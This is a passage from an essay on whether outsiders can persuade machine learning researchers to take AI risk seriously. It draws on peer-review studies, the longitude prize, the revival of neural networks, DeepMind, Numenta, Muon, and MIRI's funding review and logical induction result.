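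*Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between novelty and reviewers' recommendations. There was some link in the physics journals, where reviewers preferred papers that combined unusual elements with well-established ones. Journal reviewers usually see finished work, whereas Boudreau's evaluators saw only plans, which may explain part of the difference in results. If so, a safety researcher with an unfamiliar idea would do better to build it into a standard experiment and submit the results than to ask for approval in advance.

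### Luck

Reviewers would disagree even if they had no prejudices. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Tomkins and colleagues cite an estimate from this experiment that only 38–64% of the accepted papers would have got in again if the committee had repeated the selection. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test with 10% of the submissions to NeurIPS 2021 (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). Reviewers didn't know that another committee had the same paper. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and a second run would have changed roughly half of the accepted list.

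This matters more to outsiders than to large laboratories. If a strong paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference, and the decisions are independent, one such paper in eight will be rejected three times in a row. A laboratory that submits 40 papers a year will hardly notice, but an outsider with one paper may lose a year or give up. Acceptance also becomes a weaker signal of the author's ability, as theorems did once AI tools could produce them.

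Chance also makes some well-known evidence of prejudice harder to interpret. With the authors' permission, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 psychology papers to the journals that had published them, using invented names and obscure affiliations. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a matching set of papers under famous names, and selective journals might have rejected many of those too.

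### Solvers nobody could see

Outsiders seem to do much better in contests where judges see only the solution. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. Up to 80,000 people could see the problems, and 993 submitted solutions. The companies chose winners without knowing who had entered, and declared 49 of the problems solved.

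Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the entrants and analysed 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. They asked each person to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far the problem lay outside their own field. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The researchers suggest that people from other fields bring methods that specialists haven't tried, and mention a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve what a company had taken for a chemistry problem.

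The study is observational, and the effect is small. It fell short of statistical significance when the researchers excluded people who had worked in teams. Entrants rated their own distance from the problem after they had done the work, so winners may have remembered the problem as less familiar than it was. The contests also favoured outsiders, since the companies posted problems that specialists had failed to solve. These outsiders were not amateurs, as 65% of the respondents had doctorates.

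Still, the study is a reasonable guide to when an outsider's work can succeed on its merits. Each company stated in advance what would count as a solution. Benchmarks provide a similar test, but warnings of catastrophe do not. InnoCentive also kept the companies and solvers anonymous to each other, so a company could buy and use a solution without knowing whose it was. Even when a company accepted a solver's method, the solver gained no standing with that company to draw on in a later argument.

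### Argument on its own

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes what happened when people with opposing views gave each other's arguments sustained attention, as experts might do for an outsider who had got past these obstacles. The institute had found large disagreements about AI in a forecasting tournament in 2022. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people to work out why they disagreed. Some were experts worried about AI, and the others were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records.

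The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

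This suggests that if a technical result only persuades people to read an argument, they may read it carefully and still disagree. But the sample was tiny, and the sceptics were mostly not ML researchers. The participants had also already formed opinions, and they gave these estimates in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI. The institute didn't vary the credentials of the people making the arguments, so the project can't show whether sceptics would have given more weight to the same arguments from someone whose technical work they admired.

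### An experiment that would test the strategy

None of these studies follows experts from an outsider's technical result to a change in their beliefs about AI. An experiment could do so by recruiting several safety advocates who have little standing in ML but have each produced a real technical result. Each would write an essay on catastrophic risk, and a large sample of ML researchers would each read one essay with a short biography of its author. The experimenters would randomly assign readers to four groups:

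- One group would get a biography with no mention of technical work.
- Another would also read about a strong result by the author that had nothing to do with the essay.
- Another would read about an experiment by the author that had confirmed a prediction made in the essay.
- The remaining group would read about that same experiment without learning who had done it.

Comparing the two groups that read about the confirmed prediction would separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the credit given to its author. All the biographies would be true and differ only in what they left out. Tomkins and colleagues similarly ruled out lying to anyone in their experiment. Using several authors and essays would avoid the weakness of a study that uses a single manuscript.

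Before and after the reading, participants would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, with other questions included to disguise the purpose. They would also rate the author's competence and say whether they wanted to read more. ML researchers have already given their reactions to safety readings in a small pilot study, but giving an opinion takes little commitment. The experimenters could also offer each participant some free computing time for either a safety project or their own work, and check six months later what they had done with it.

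Such a study would have to be large. If 10% of readers without the extra information chose the safety project, a good chance of detecting a rise to 15% would require about 700 people per group, or 2,800 in all. At the response rate that Huber and colleagues achieved, that would take more than 17,000 invitations. Measuring only changes in belief would take fewer people, but it would not show whether anyone acted on their new beliefs.

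If the unrelated result raised readers' opinion of the author but not their belief in the essay, the strategy would fail because the author's credibility didn't carry over to the essay's claims. If the confirmed prediction changed minds equally well with and without its author's name, advocates could ignore who gets the credit and put their effort into better experiments. A single essay can't reproduce the effect of working alongside someone for years, so a negative result would be stronger evidence against the quick version of the strategy than against joining the field and dissenting later.

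## Historical cases: the marine chronometer, neural networks and later outsiders in AI

The experiments on reviewers lasted weeks or months. Historical cases can show what happens over decades, although nobody can rerun them with a different author. One of the best documented is that of John Harrison, an English carpenter who built a clock accurate enough to find a ship's position at sea. Parliament settled his claim 43 years after he first approached the authorities.

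### Harrison and the longitude prize

Longitude is position east or west. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator can work out the ship's longitude from the difference between the local time and the time at the home port. The Sun gives the local time, but the home time was hard to know because in 1700 no clock ran reliably on a moving ship. Many astronomers hoped to use the Moon as the clock by measuring its distance from certain stars and comparing the measurement with tables.

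In 1707 four British warships struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly and nearly 2,000 men died. People blamed the disaster on the fleet's not knowing its longitude. In 1714 Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude accurate to half a degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £10,000 for one degree. The top prize was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), an account of recent research on the prize. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes of clock time, so to win the top prize on a six-week voyage, a clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day.

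Anyone could compete, whatever their nationality or credentials. The method had to work on a voyage to the West Indies and be "practicable and useful at sea". The judges, later called the Board of Longitude, were astronomers, mathematicians, politicians and naval officers. Isaac Newton, the most eminent of them, wrote in 1721 that the answer would come from "the ablest Astronomers", not from watchmakers.

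*Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle* (Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza, 2017) uses the Board's minutes to reconstruct Harrison's case. He had no formal education and learned physics from a book of lectures and Newton's *Principia*. In 1730 he took his drawings to London and met Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, who sent him to the watchmaker George Graham. Graham lent him money and later arranged for him to show his first sea clock to the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific society, before he approached the Board. Five fellows of the Society signed a certificate recommending a trial.

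On the way back from that trial, a voyage to Lisbon in 1736, Harrison correctly identified a headland when the ship's reckoning was more than 60 miles out. For about 20 years, the scientific establishment treated this outsider rather well. After the trial, the Board met for the first time since its creation and gave him money for a second clock. By 1760 it had paid him £3,250 towards further clocks, and the Royal Society had awarded him its highest medal.

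Harrison's trouble with the Board started when he was close to winning the prize. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch about five inches across, sailed to Jamaica in 1761. After 147 days, including the return voyage, it was wrong by 1 minute 54.5 seconds, just inside the two minutes allowed. The Board paid him £1,500 and demanded another trial. By then Halley, Graham and his other main supporters were dead, and astronomers had much better tables of the Moon's motion. On the second trial, to Barbados in 1764, the watch's error was 39.2 seconds, about a third of the limit.

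Nevil Maskelyne, who was developing the rival lunar method, had sailed to Barbados to help assess the watch. He became Astronomer Royal in February 1765 and joined the Board the next day. The Board accepted that the watch had been accurate enough, but now took "practicable and useful" to mean that other people could make and use such watches. A new Act promised Harrison, who was 72, half the prize once he had explained how the watch worked. For the other half, the Board wanted two copies that passed further trials, which it didn't specify.

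Harrison took the watch apart in front of a committee and received his £10,000, less what the Board had already advanced. Another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, made a copy that Captain James Cook took to the South Seas in 1772 and praised in his reports. Harrison finally appealed to King George III, who tested his next watch privately and backed him. In 1773 Parliament voted him £8,750. Over the years he received £23,065 in total, more than the top prize.

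### Was the Board unreasonable?

Cattani and colleagues give some support to the popular story that jealous astronomers cheated a lone genius, since the Board did change its tests after Harrison had met the original one. But they also quote a Board member, Viscount Barrington, who didn't doubt that the watch had worked but wanted to know whether anyone else could make one. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude*, similarly describe a dispute about testing, disclosure and replication, alongside accusations of self-interest.

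The Board also had good reason to be wary of people with schemes. According to AIP, failures and frauds were common enough that the search for longitude gained a reputation a little like perpetual motion's. A single watch that took a gifted craftsman years to build was also not yet much use to a navy, which needed watches that other makers could copy. ML researchers make a similar demand when they ask for code they can run themselves.

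Once other makers could produce cheaper chronometers, even Harrison's old opponent Maskelyne came to support them. He championed Thomas Earnshaw's sturdier models, according to Oikofuge's *Rebekah Higgitt (Ed.): Maskelyne*, a review of a book about him. Navies eventually made chronometers standard equipment. The historian Jim Bennett, quoted in The Map Room's *Harrison Reassessed*, doubts that Harrison solved the longitude problem "in a practical sense", because other people turned his invention into something most ships could carry.

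Harrison's success at sea did less to win acceptance for his other ideas. In 1775, two years after Parliament's award, he published a book on clockmaking in which he claimed that a pendulum clock built on his principles could stay within a second over 100 days. The *Monthly Review* called him "utterly unqualified" to explain his own inventions. His fame had given readers a reason to take the claim seriously, but they found the book unreadable and had no clock to test. In 2015 a modern clock built on his principles achieved that accuracy in a trial at Greenwich.

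### Three conditions for an outsider's success

Cattani and colleagues attribute Harrison's success to three conditions.

An outsider has to keep trying. Harrison rebuilt his timekeeper for decades, moved to London, petitioned Parliament and published pamphlets against the Board. He wrote so poorly that James Short, an instrument maker and fellow of the Royal Society, had to help him write them.

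An outsider also needs several audiences that want different things. Astronomers preferred the lunar method, which was based on published science, and some had spent their careers on it. Sailors wanted something easy to use, and the lunar method could take hours of calculation. The Royal Society liked practical inventions. When one group turned against Harrison, he could look for support from another. An audience's views can also change because its members change, as happened with the astronomers on the Board between 1737 and 1765.

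Finally, a shock from outside the field has to make people look for new answers. The 1707 wreck led to a prize open to carpenters and made the judges consider proposals they would otherwise have ignored.

It is easy to fit these conditions to a success after the fact. The wreck happened 23 years before Harrison first went to London, and most successful inventions probably had some crisis in the preceding quarter-century and some sympathetic audience. Cattani and colleagues say they use the case to develop a theory, not to test one. They do specify that a superior invention could fail if one hostile audience dominates, if there is no shock, or if the inventor can't win over any audience.

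Their example of failure is General Motors' EV1 electric car, which the company developed after California ordered carmakers in 1990 to start selling zero-emission vehicles. Drivers liked it, but a later chairman of the regulator favoured fuel cells, carmakers lobbied against the rule, and the programme had ended by the close of 2003. General Motors was hardly an outsider, but the case shows that a working product can fail because the people judging it have changed.

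Safety advocates also have several audiences, including companies, universities, governments and the public, so rejection by conference reviewers need not be final. But Parliament had told Harrison how accurate his clock had to be, and Cattani and colleagues suspect that where success is harder to measure, outsiders without credentials have a harder time and depend more on persuasion. In a later article, *Lessons Learned From Outside Innovators*, Ferriani and Cattani (2025) advise outsiders to translate new ideas into insiders' language. Short did this for Harrison, and similar help would have been useful to the safety researchers who told Krueger that they didn't know how to write ML papers.

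### Neural networks in exile

The return of neural networks is the closest parallel within AI to Harrison's story. A neural network consists of layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, made these networks exciting in the 1980s, but most of the excitement had gone by the late 1990s.

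*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the bad years for neural network research, drawing on interviews, publication records and researchers' recollections. From 1995 to 2007, the field had little institutional support and conferences rejected its papers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio led a small group that kept working with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One computer vision researcher recalled that when LeCun visited the laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him.

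Their rivals used support vector machines, which worked very well on small datasets and had better mathematical theory behind them. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a suitable algorithm is sure to find the lowest possible error. Training a neural network is non-convex, and it may stop at a point where small changes no longer reduce the error, even if the error is still far from the lowest possible. In 2007, after the conference now called NeurIPS had rejected their papers, the neural network researchers ran their own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver. LeCun gave a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" and argued that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory needs to change.

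The critics also had technical objections. One interviewee said only about five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work, and that LeCun's ten-layer network did no better than its predecessors. LeCun replied that there wasn't yet enough data. He turned out to be right, but someone whose method would never work could have given the same reply.

In computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images, the standard approach to recognising objects in the mid-2000s was to design by hand the features that a program should look for, such as patterns of edges, and then pass them to a support vector machine (slides by LeCun, 2013). A neural network learned its own features from the pixels. Many vision researchers also objected to this because they thought it left them with nothing to understand.

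In 2012 reviewers for CVPR, the leading vision conference, gave very low scores to a paper by LeCun and colleagues on labelling every part of a scene, even though its system had beaten the best published results on standard datasets. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports that reviewers marked LeCun's paper down because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun withdrew the paper and complained to the programme chair that papers on learned features had always struggled at vision conferences. ICML then accepted it. So a good benchmark score did not always satisfy reviewers, even in a field that relied on benchmarks.

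### What AlexNet did

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by paid online workers. Its yearly contest, which began in 2010, gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and tested their programs on 150,000 others. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

The 2012 entry by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable parameters in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning they slid small filters across the image to detect the same patterns everywhere. The last three combined the results to assign the image to one of the 1,000 categories.

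LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. AlexNet was much larger, and several techniques made it possible to train.

- Each unit used the function f(x) = max(0, x), which passes on positive signals unchanged and blocks negative ones. In a smaller test network, this reached a given level of training error six times as fast as the usual S-shaped function.
- Krizhevsky wrote fast code that split the network across two graphics cards made for gaming. Training took five to six days.
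- The team cropped and mirrored the training images at random, so that the network couldn't simply memorise them.
- In a technique called dropout, a random half of the units in some layers were silent at each training step, so no unit could rely too much on particular others.

AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best team, so it made about 42% fewer errors. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) gives AlexNet's error as 16.4%, which the team got by averaging five networks. Adding two more networks that had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet images lowered the error to 15.3%. Even 16.4% was almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's error.

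The organisers presented the results at a vision conference in Florence that October. The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed said that Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these networks were really so different from those of the 1980s, and that he answered that they were exactly the same. The account is colourful and not always reliable (it gives Krizhevsky's age as about 17, though he was a graduate student), but it conveys how shocked people were.

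### How fast the field switched

Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet challenge in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in its main contest in 2012. The vast majority of entries used deep networks in 2013, and almost all of the 36 teams did in 2014, according to the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Harrison's judges had worried that nobody could copy his watch, but AlexNet's creators published their code. One team in the 2013 contest built on it in *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013).

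Switching was also in researchers' interests. They could keep their jobs, datasets and contest, and get better scores within a year. They had to give up years of work on hand-designed features, but not the goal of recognising objects in images.

The choice of test mattered as well as the size of the margin. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber points out that convolutional networks from his laboratory had won a contest on recognising traffic signs in 2011. They made about a third as many errors as the nearest rival program and half as many as people. Schmidhuber is not neutral, since he wants more credit for that work, but the result makes it harder to explain why the vision community waited another year to accept such networks. Doubters could treat traffic signs as a narrow special case, whereas vision researchers had built ImageNet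 themselves to represent their main problem.

### How far were they outsiders?

The winners had much more standing than Harrison. Hinton was a professor at Toronto and a fellow of the Royal Society, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever were his students. LeCun was a professor in New York with a long record in vision. According to CVPR's biography of him, he was its programme chair in 2006 and served on the boards of two leading vision journals. His software read 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States in the early 2000s. Even the conference in Florence published LeCun's *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2012), on learned visual features.

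The neural network researchers had training, jobs, publications and contacts, but their method was out of fashion. This makes their case less encouraging for real outsiders. Even with those advantages they had to wait many years, and they could keep going because they had salaries, students and a patient funder. Someone without a post probably would not have kept at it from 1995 to 2012.

The acceptance was also limited. Vision researchers adopted the networks and came to believe that learned features beat hand-designed ones, a claim the contest had tested directly. Hinton also had a larger theory that human thoughts are patterns of activity across many neurons rather than strings of symbols. Vision researchers could use AlexNet without taking a position on that theory, and Cardon and colleagues observe that the ambition to explain thought means much less to the practical users who came later.

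Recognition also brought power. Google bought the company that Hinton and his two students had founded (Thorpe, 2019, slides). When Hinton and Bengio publicly warned about AI roughly a decade later, they were among the most honoured people in the field.

### DeepMind

The founders of DeepMind are a better match for the safety question, because they held unpopular views about AI before they had any famous results. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could learn to do almost any intellectual task. Few academics at the time would admit to that goal. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), discussed the dangers of such a system, and in a 2011 interview on Less Wrong he named AI as the top risk to humanity this century.

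The company's first well-known result was a program that learned to play Atari video games. It saw only the screen and the score. For each possible move a, a network estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward from making that move in situation s. After each move, training pushed the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next possible moves a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In 2013 the program beat earlier methods on six of seven games. By 2015 the same design, with the same settings, had learned 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many experts had expected this to take another decade.

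These results made the view that general AI was reasonable to work on much more credible. A single design that learned dozens of games was evidence of generality, though only within games. Google bought the company in January 2014, four years after its founding, and other laboratories took up the same kind of learning.

The view that such systems might be dangerous gained much less acceptance. Neither result showed a machine escaping anyone's control, and Krueger's colleagues were still dismissing *Superintelligence* as philosophy the year after the Atari paper. AlphaGo may have persuaded some people that powerful AI would arrive sooner, which makes the danger more urgent for anyone who already believes in it, but a sceptic could admire the engineering without accepting the danger. The founders did get Google to promise an ethics board as part of the sale, but they could do this without first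 convincing the ML community because they owned something Google wanted.

Hassabis and Legg weren't complete outsiders either. They had doctorates and had met at a respected neuroscience institute, and DeepMind recruited researchers who had trained with Hinton and LeCun.

### Numenta

Jeff Hawkins had money and was famous for inventing the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, but that achievement was in another field. He had wanted to study the brain since around 1980, when MIT's AI laboratory rejected his application for graduate study. He set out a theory of intelligence in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* and co-founded a company, Numenta, in 2005 to develop it.

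The theory treats the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, as a machine for predicting what will happen next. Numenta's software imitated this with sparse patterns, in which only a few of many artificial cells are active at once, and learned sequences continuously instead of in one long training run. In a later version of the theory, thousands of small columns in the neocortex each learn a model of an object and vote on what they are sensing.

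Readers liked the book, and Numenta published in neuroscience journals, but Numenta produced no leading result on a benchmark that ML researchers cared about. Its best-known scores came from a test it had designed for spotting anomalies in streams of data. In an online question session in 2014, LeCun said Hawkins had the right intuition, but the hard part was turning such ideas into something that worked. More than 20 years after Numenta's founding, mainstream ML has adopted neither its software nor its theory.

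Numenta may have lacked a benchmark result because its methods didn't work very well, so the missing result may not be why it failed. Still, the case shows that fame from a product in another industry can bring a theory readers and money without convincing specialists.

### Muon

Keller Jordan's Muon took months where the other cases took years. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Most large models used one called AdamW, which scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon handles a whole layer at once. It averages recent adjustments into a matrix M, which can be written as

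M = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of each. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, so that every direction has about the same strength and a few dominant ones can't drown out the rest. Exact calculation would be slow, so it uses five rounds of matrix multiplication to get close enough.

Jordan tested the optimizer Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In October 2024, Muon improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. Jordan described it in a blog post that December and never wrote a conference paper about it. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. In July, it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon. OpenAI had hired Jordan by then.

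Jordan had published at ICLR in 2023 but had no professorship or large laboratory to give the post credibility. Readers could run the code and time it themselves, so they didn't need to trust Jordan.

Jordan also argued in the post that the literature was full of unused optimisers that had supposedly beaten AdamW, largely because researchers compared their new optimisers with badly tuned versions of AdamW. Jordan wanted the field to rely on open contests, where rivals have every reason to tune the old method well. Muon was a good example of this, and such contests have become more popular, but conferences still accept optimiser papers without them. If an argument so closely tied to Muon's success spread more slowly than its code, an optimiser's success would probably do even less to spread an argument about human extinction.

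### Survivorship bias

| Case | Result that impressed people | Time to recognition | What insiders accepted | What they mostly did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison | A watch wrong by 39 seconds after crossing the Atlantic | 43 years (1730–1773) | Clocks as a way to find longitude | His wider theory of clockmaking |
| Neural networks | 42% fewer errors than the runner-up on ImageNet | 23 years (1989–2012) | Networks that learn their own features | Networks as a theory of human thought |
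| DeepMind | Atari games, then Go | 3 to 6 years (2010–2016) | Learning from rewards, and general AI as a goal | The founders' worries about catastrophe |
| Numenta | None on a widely used benchmark | None in over 20 years | Very little | Its theory of intelligence |
| Muon | Faster training in a public contest | 4 to 9 months (2024–2025) | The optimiser | Open contests as the normal test |

Four of these five cases are successes, but we can't tell from them how often outsiders succeed, because people write histories of Harrison and others like him because they won. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, an essay in praise of outsiders, lists a draper who first saw bacteria, a musician who discovered Uranus and a patent examiner who changed physics. It reports that 14 of 18 winners of major prizes for work connecting AI with brain science had at least partly interdisciplinary training,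 but it doesn't count the people with similar training who won nothing.

The missing failures can completely change the picture. Suppose 3,000 outsiders and 100 insiders try to solve some set of problems, and 15 of the outsiders and 5 of the insiders succeed. A historian would find that outsiders were responsible for three-quarters of the successes, and might advise young scientists to stay outside. But an outsider's chance of success was 0.5% and an insider's was 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

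The longitude prize is unusual because some record of the losers survives. *Examples of Early Proposals to Solve the Longitude Problem*, an appendix to the study of Harrison, describes Jane Squire's plan to divide the sky into more than 1.25 million numbered spaces, each of which a navigator would learn to recognise. She published it in 1731 and again in 1743, but the Board never considered it. William Whiston, a former Cambridge professor, and the mathematician Humphry Ditton wanted to anchor ships along the trade routes and have them fire rockets at midnight. They had better credentials than Harrison, but their plan failed. Squire was about as persistent as Harrison in the 1730s and faced the same Board after the same shipwreck, but she didn't have a method that worked.

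It would have been hard to predict which outsiders would succeed. In 2005, neural network researchers and Numenta both drew on the brain, promised much more than they could yet deliver, and had critics who asked for better results. Citation studies are a better guide to how often recognition comes late, because they follow obscure papers as well as famous ones.

Survivorship bias affects estimates of how often outsiders succeed more than it affects the last two columns of the table, which compare what happened to different ideas of the same people. If impressive results regularly led insiders to accept an author's other opinions, the effect should be easiest to see among the most famous successes, and it is hard to see even there. Insiders accepted what the result had directly tested and used it for their own purposes. Five cases can't establish a rule, though, and a search for counterexamples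 might find some.

The accepted ideas also did not require insiders to change their goals. Sailors already wanted to know their longitude, and vision researchers already wanted fewer errors. Accepting the safety perspective would require researchers to change their priorities, and perhaps to leave unbuilt some systems they could build. Of the views in the table, only the DeepMind founders' worries implied such a change, and two spectacular results did little to spread them.

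## Safety theorems and argument papers judged by machine learning researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a better test of the outsider's strategy than DeepMind. Its staff had few ties to machine learning, and its technical results grew directly out of its worries about AI. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly wrote about the dangers of AI, tried to influence intellectuals and helped to run a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and took up mathematical research full time. (It has since turned to public advocacy.)

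In its main programme, Agent Foundations, MIRI studied how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI thought that people who built a very capable AI without knowing this would probably make design mistakes they couldn't correct later. The programme produced theorems about reasoners that nobody had built, and no benchmark could measure its progress.

### How reviewers judged MIRI's papers

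In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It already took the risk from AI seriously, partly because of conversations with MIRI. But its staff found MIRI's research hard to assess because much of it did not belong to any academic field, so they organised their own review.

MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, four of which it had written up. The funder had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who all worked on AI and were interested in its safety. Two of them studied each written paper in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare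 impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a theorem-proving program can reason about its own proofs. The paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The funder compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

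The advisers also doubted that the research would matter. They agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and deep learning has since produced all the leading systems.

An outsider's reputation can count for or against its arguments. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It was unsure of its own assessment and wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing, dating back to at least 2001, on how to give an AI the right goals. But it believed MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem and had put others off working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

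Before the review, MIRI predicted that its work probably wouldn't impress the reviewers without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. MIRI deserves some credit for saying this in advance. But if bad reviews were likely either way, the funder could learn little about the research from them, and MIRI offered no quick alternative test.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, replied publicly in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One outside reviewer had called the authors smart but said they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares answered that MIRI deliberately chose questions poorly suited to the field's standard methods, because other researchers would neglect them. Another reviewer objected that an algorithm that works through all possible proofs takes exponential time. Soares pointed out that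 the existing theories of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer at all, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was an advance. MIRI wanted to know whether such an algorithm could exist, while the reviewer was looking for one that people could use.

Soares thought most of the disagreement was over two other questions: how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Even an impressive theorem about ideal reasoners could not settle either one.

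### Logical induction

The fifth result had no outside review, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published it in September 2016 as *Logical Induction*. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

If a digit of π is so far along that nobody has calculated it, a sensible person would say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. The ordinary laws of probability don't permit this answer, because they require anyone who is certain of some axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. The digit's value follows from the definition of π, so its probability of being a 7 has to be 0 or 1, even for someone who can't tell which. Unlike any real reasoner, the reasoner these laws describe instantly knows every consequence of its beliefs.

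MIRI had two partial solutions in the papers under review. One respected logical relations between statements. For example, once it had found two statements to be incompatible, it never gave them probabilities that added up to more than 1. The other learned patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π it would assign a distant digit the same probability of being a 5 as of being a 3. Soares conceded that neither was very interesting alone. Surprisingly, the simple methods for achieving the two goals clashed, and logical induction came out of attempts to combine them.

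Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, between $0 and $1, is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day. A separate process keeps proving theorems and so gradually settles which shares pay.

A trader is any computer program that reads the prices each day n and computes what to buy and sell, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit the market.

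Suppose the prices of the ten statements "this digit is 0" to "this digit is 9" add up to $1.20. Exactly one of the statements is true, so a trader who sells one share of each will pay out $1 and make a certain profit of 20 cents. If the market kept overpricing digit after digit like this, the trader could keep profiting forever, so a market that satisfies the criterion must eventually stop overpricing them.

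Suppose the prices do add up to $1, but the market keeps charging 30 cents for "this digit is 7". As far as quick calculations can show, the digits of π behave like random ones, so about one in ten is a 7. A trader who sells 1,000 of these shares takes in $300 and pays out about $100. If the trader limits the number of bets open at once, its possible losses stay below a fixed sum while its winnings keep growing. To prevent this, the market has to bring the price close to 10 cents and keep it there until someone calculates the digit, when the price moves to $1 or $0.

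The main theorem is that a computer program can produce prices that satisfy the criterion. The program works through a list of all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one large trader. Each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

It follows that the price of every provable statement approaches $1 and the price of every disprovable one approaches $0. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. The reasoner can also learn to assign high prices to theorems before it has proved them. If a quick program generates an endless list of provable statements, one per day, the price of each statement on the day it appears approaches $1 as the days go by, even if the proofs are far too long for anyone to have found yet.

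None of these guarantees sets a useful limit on how long the prices can stay unreasonable, which may be an enormous number of days. The program is also much too slow to use.

### What the theorem changed

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its yearly support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. It did so mainly because an ML researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Nobody with comparable standing and an interest in safety had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work before. To a lesser extent, the increase also reflected the fact that Open Philanthropy had made several other grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

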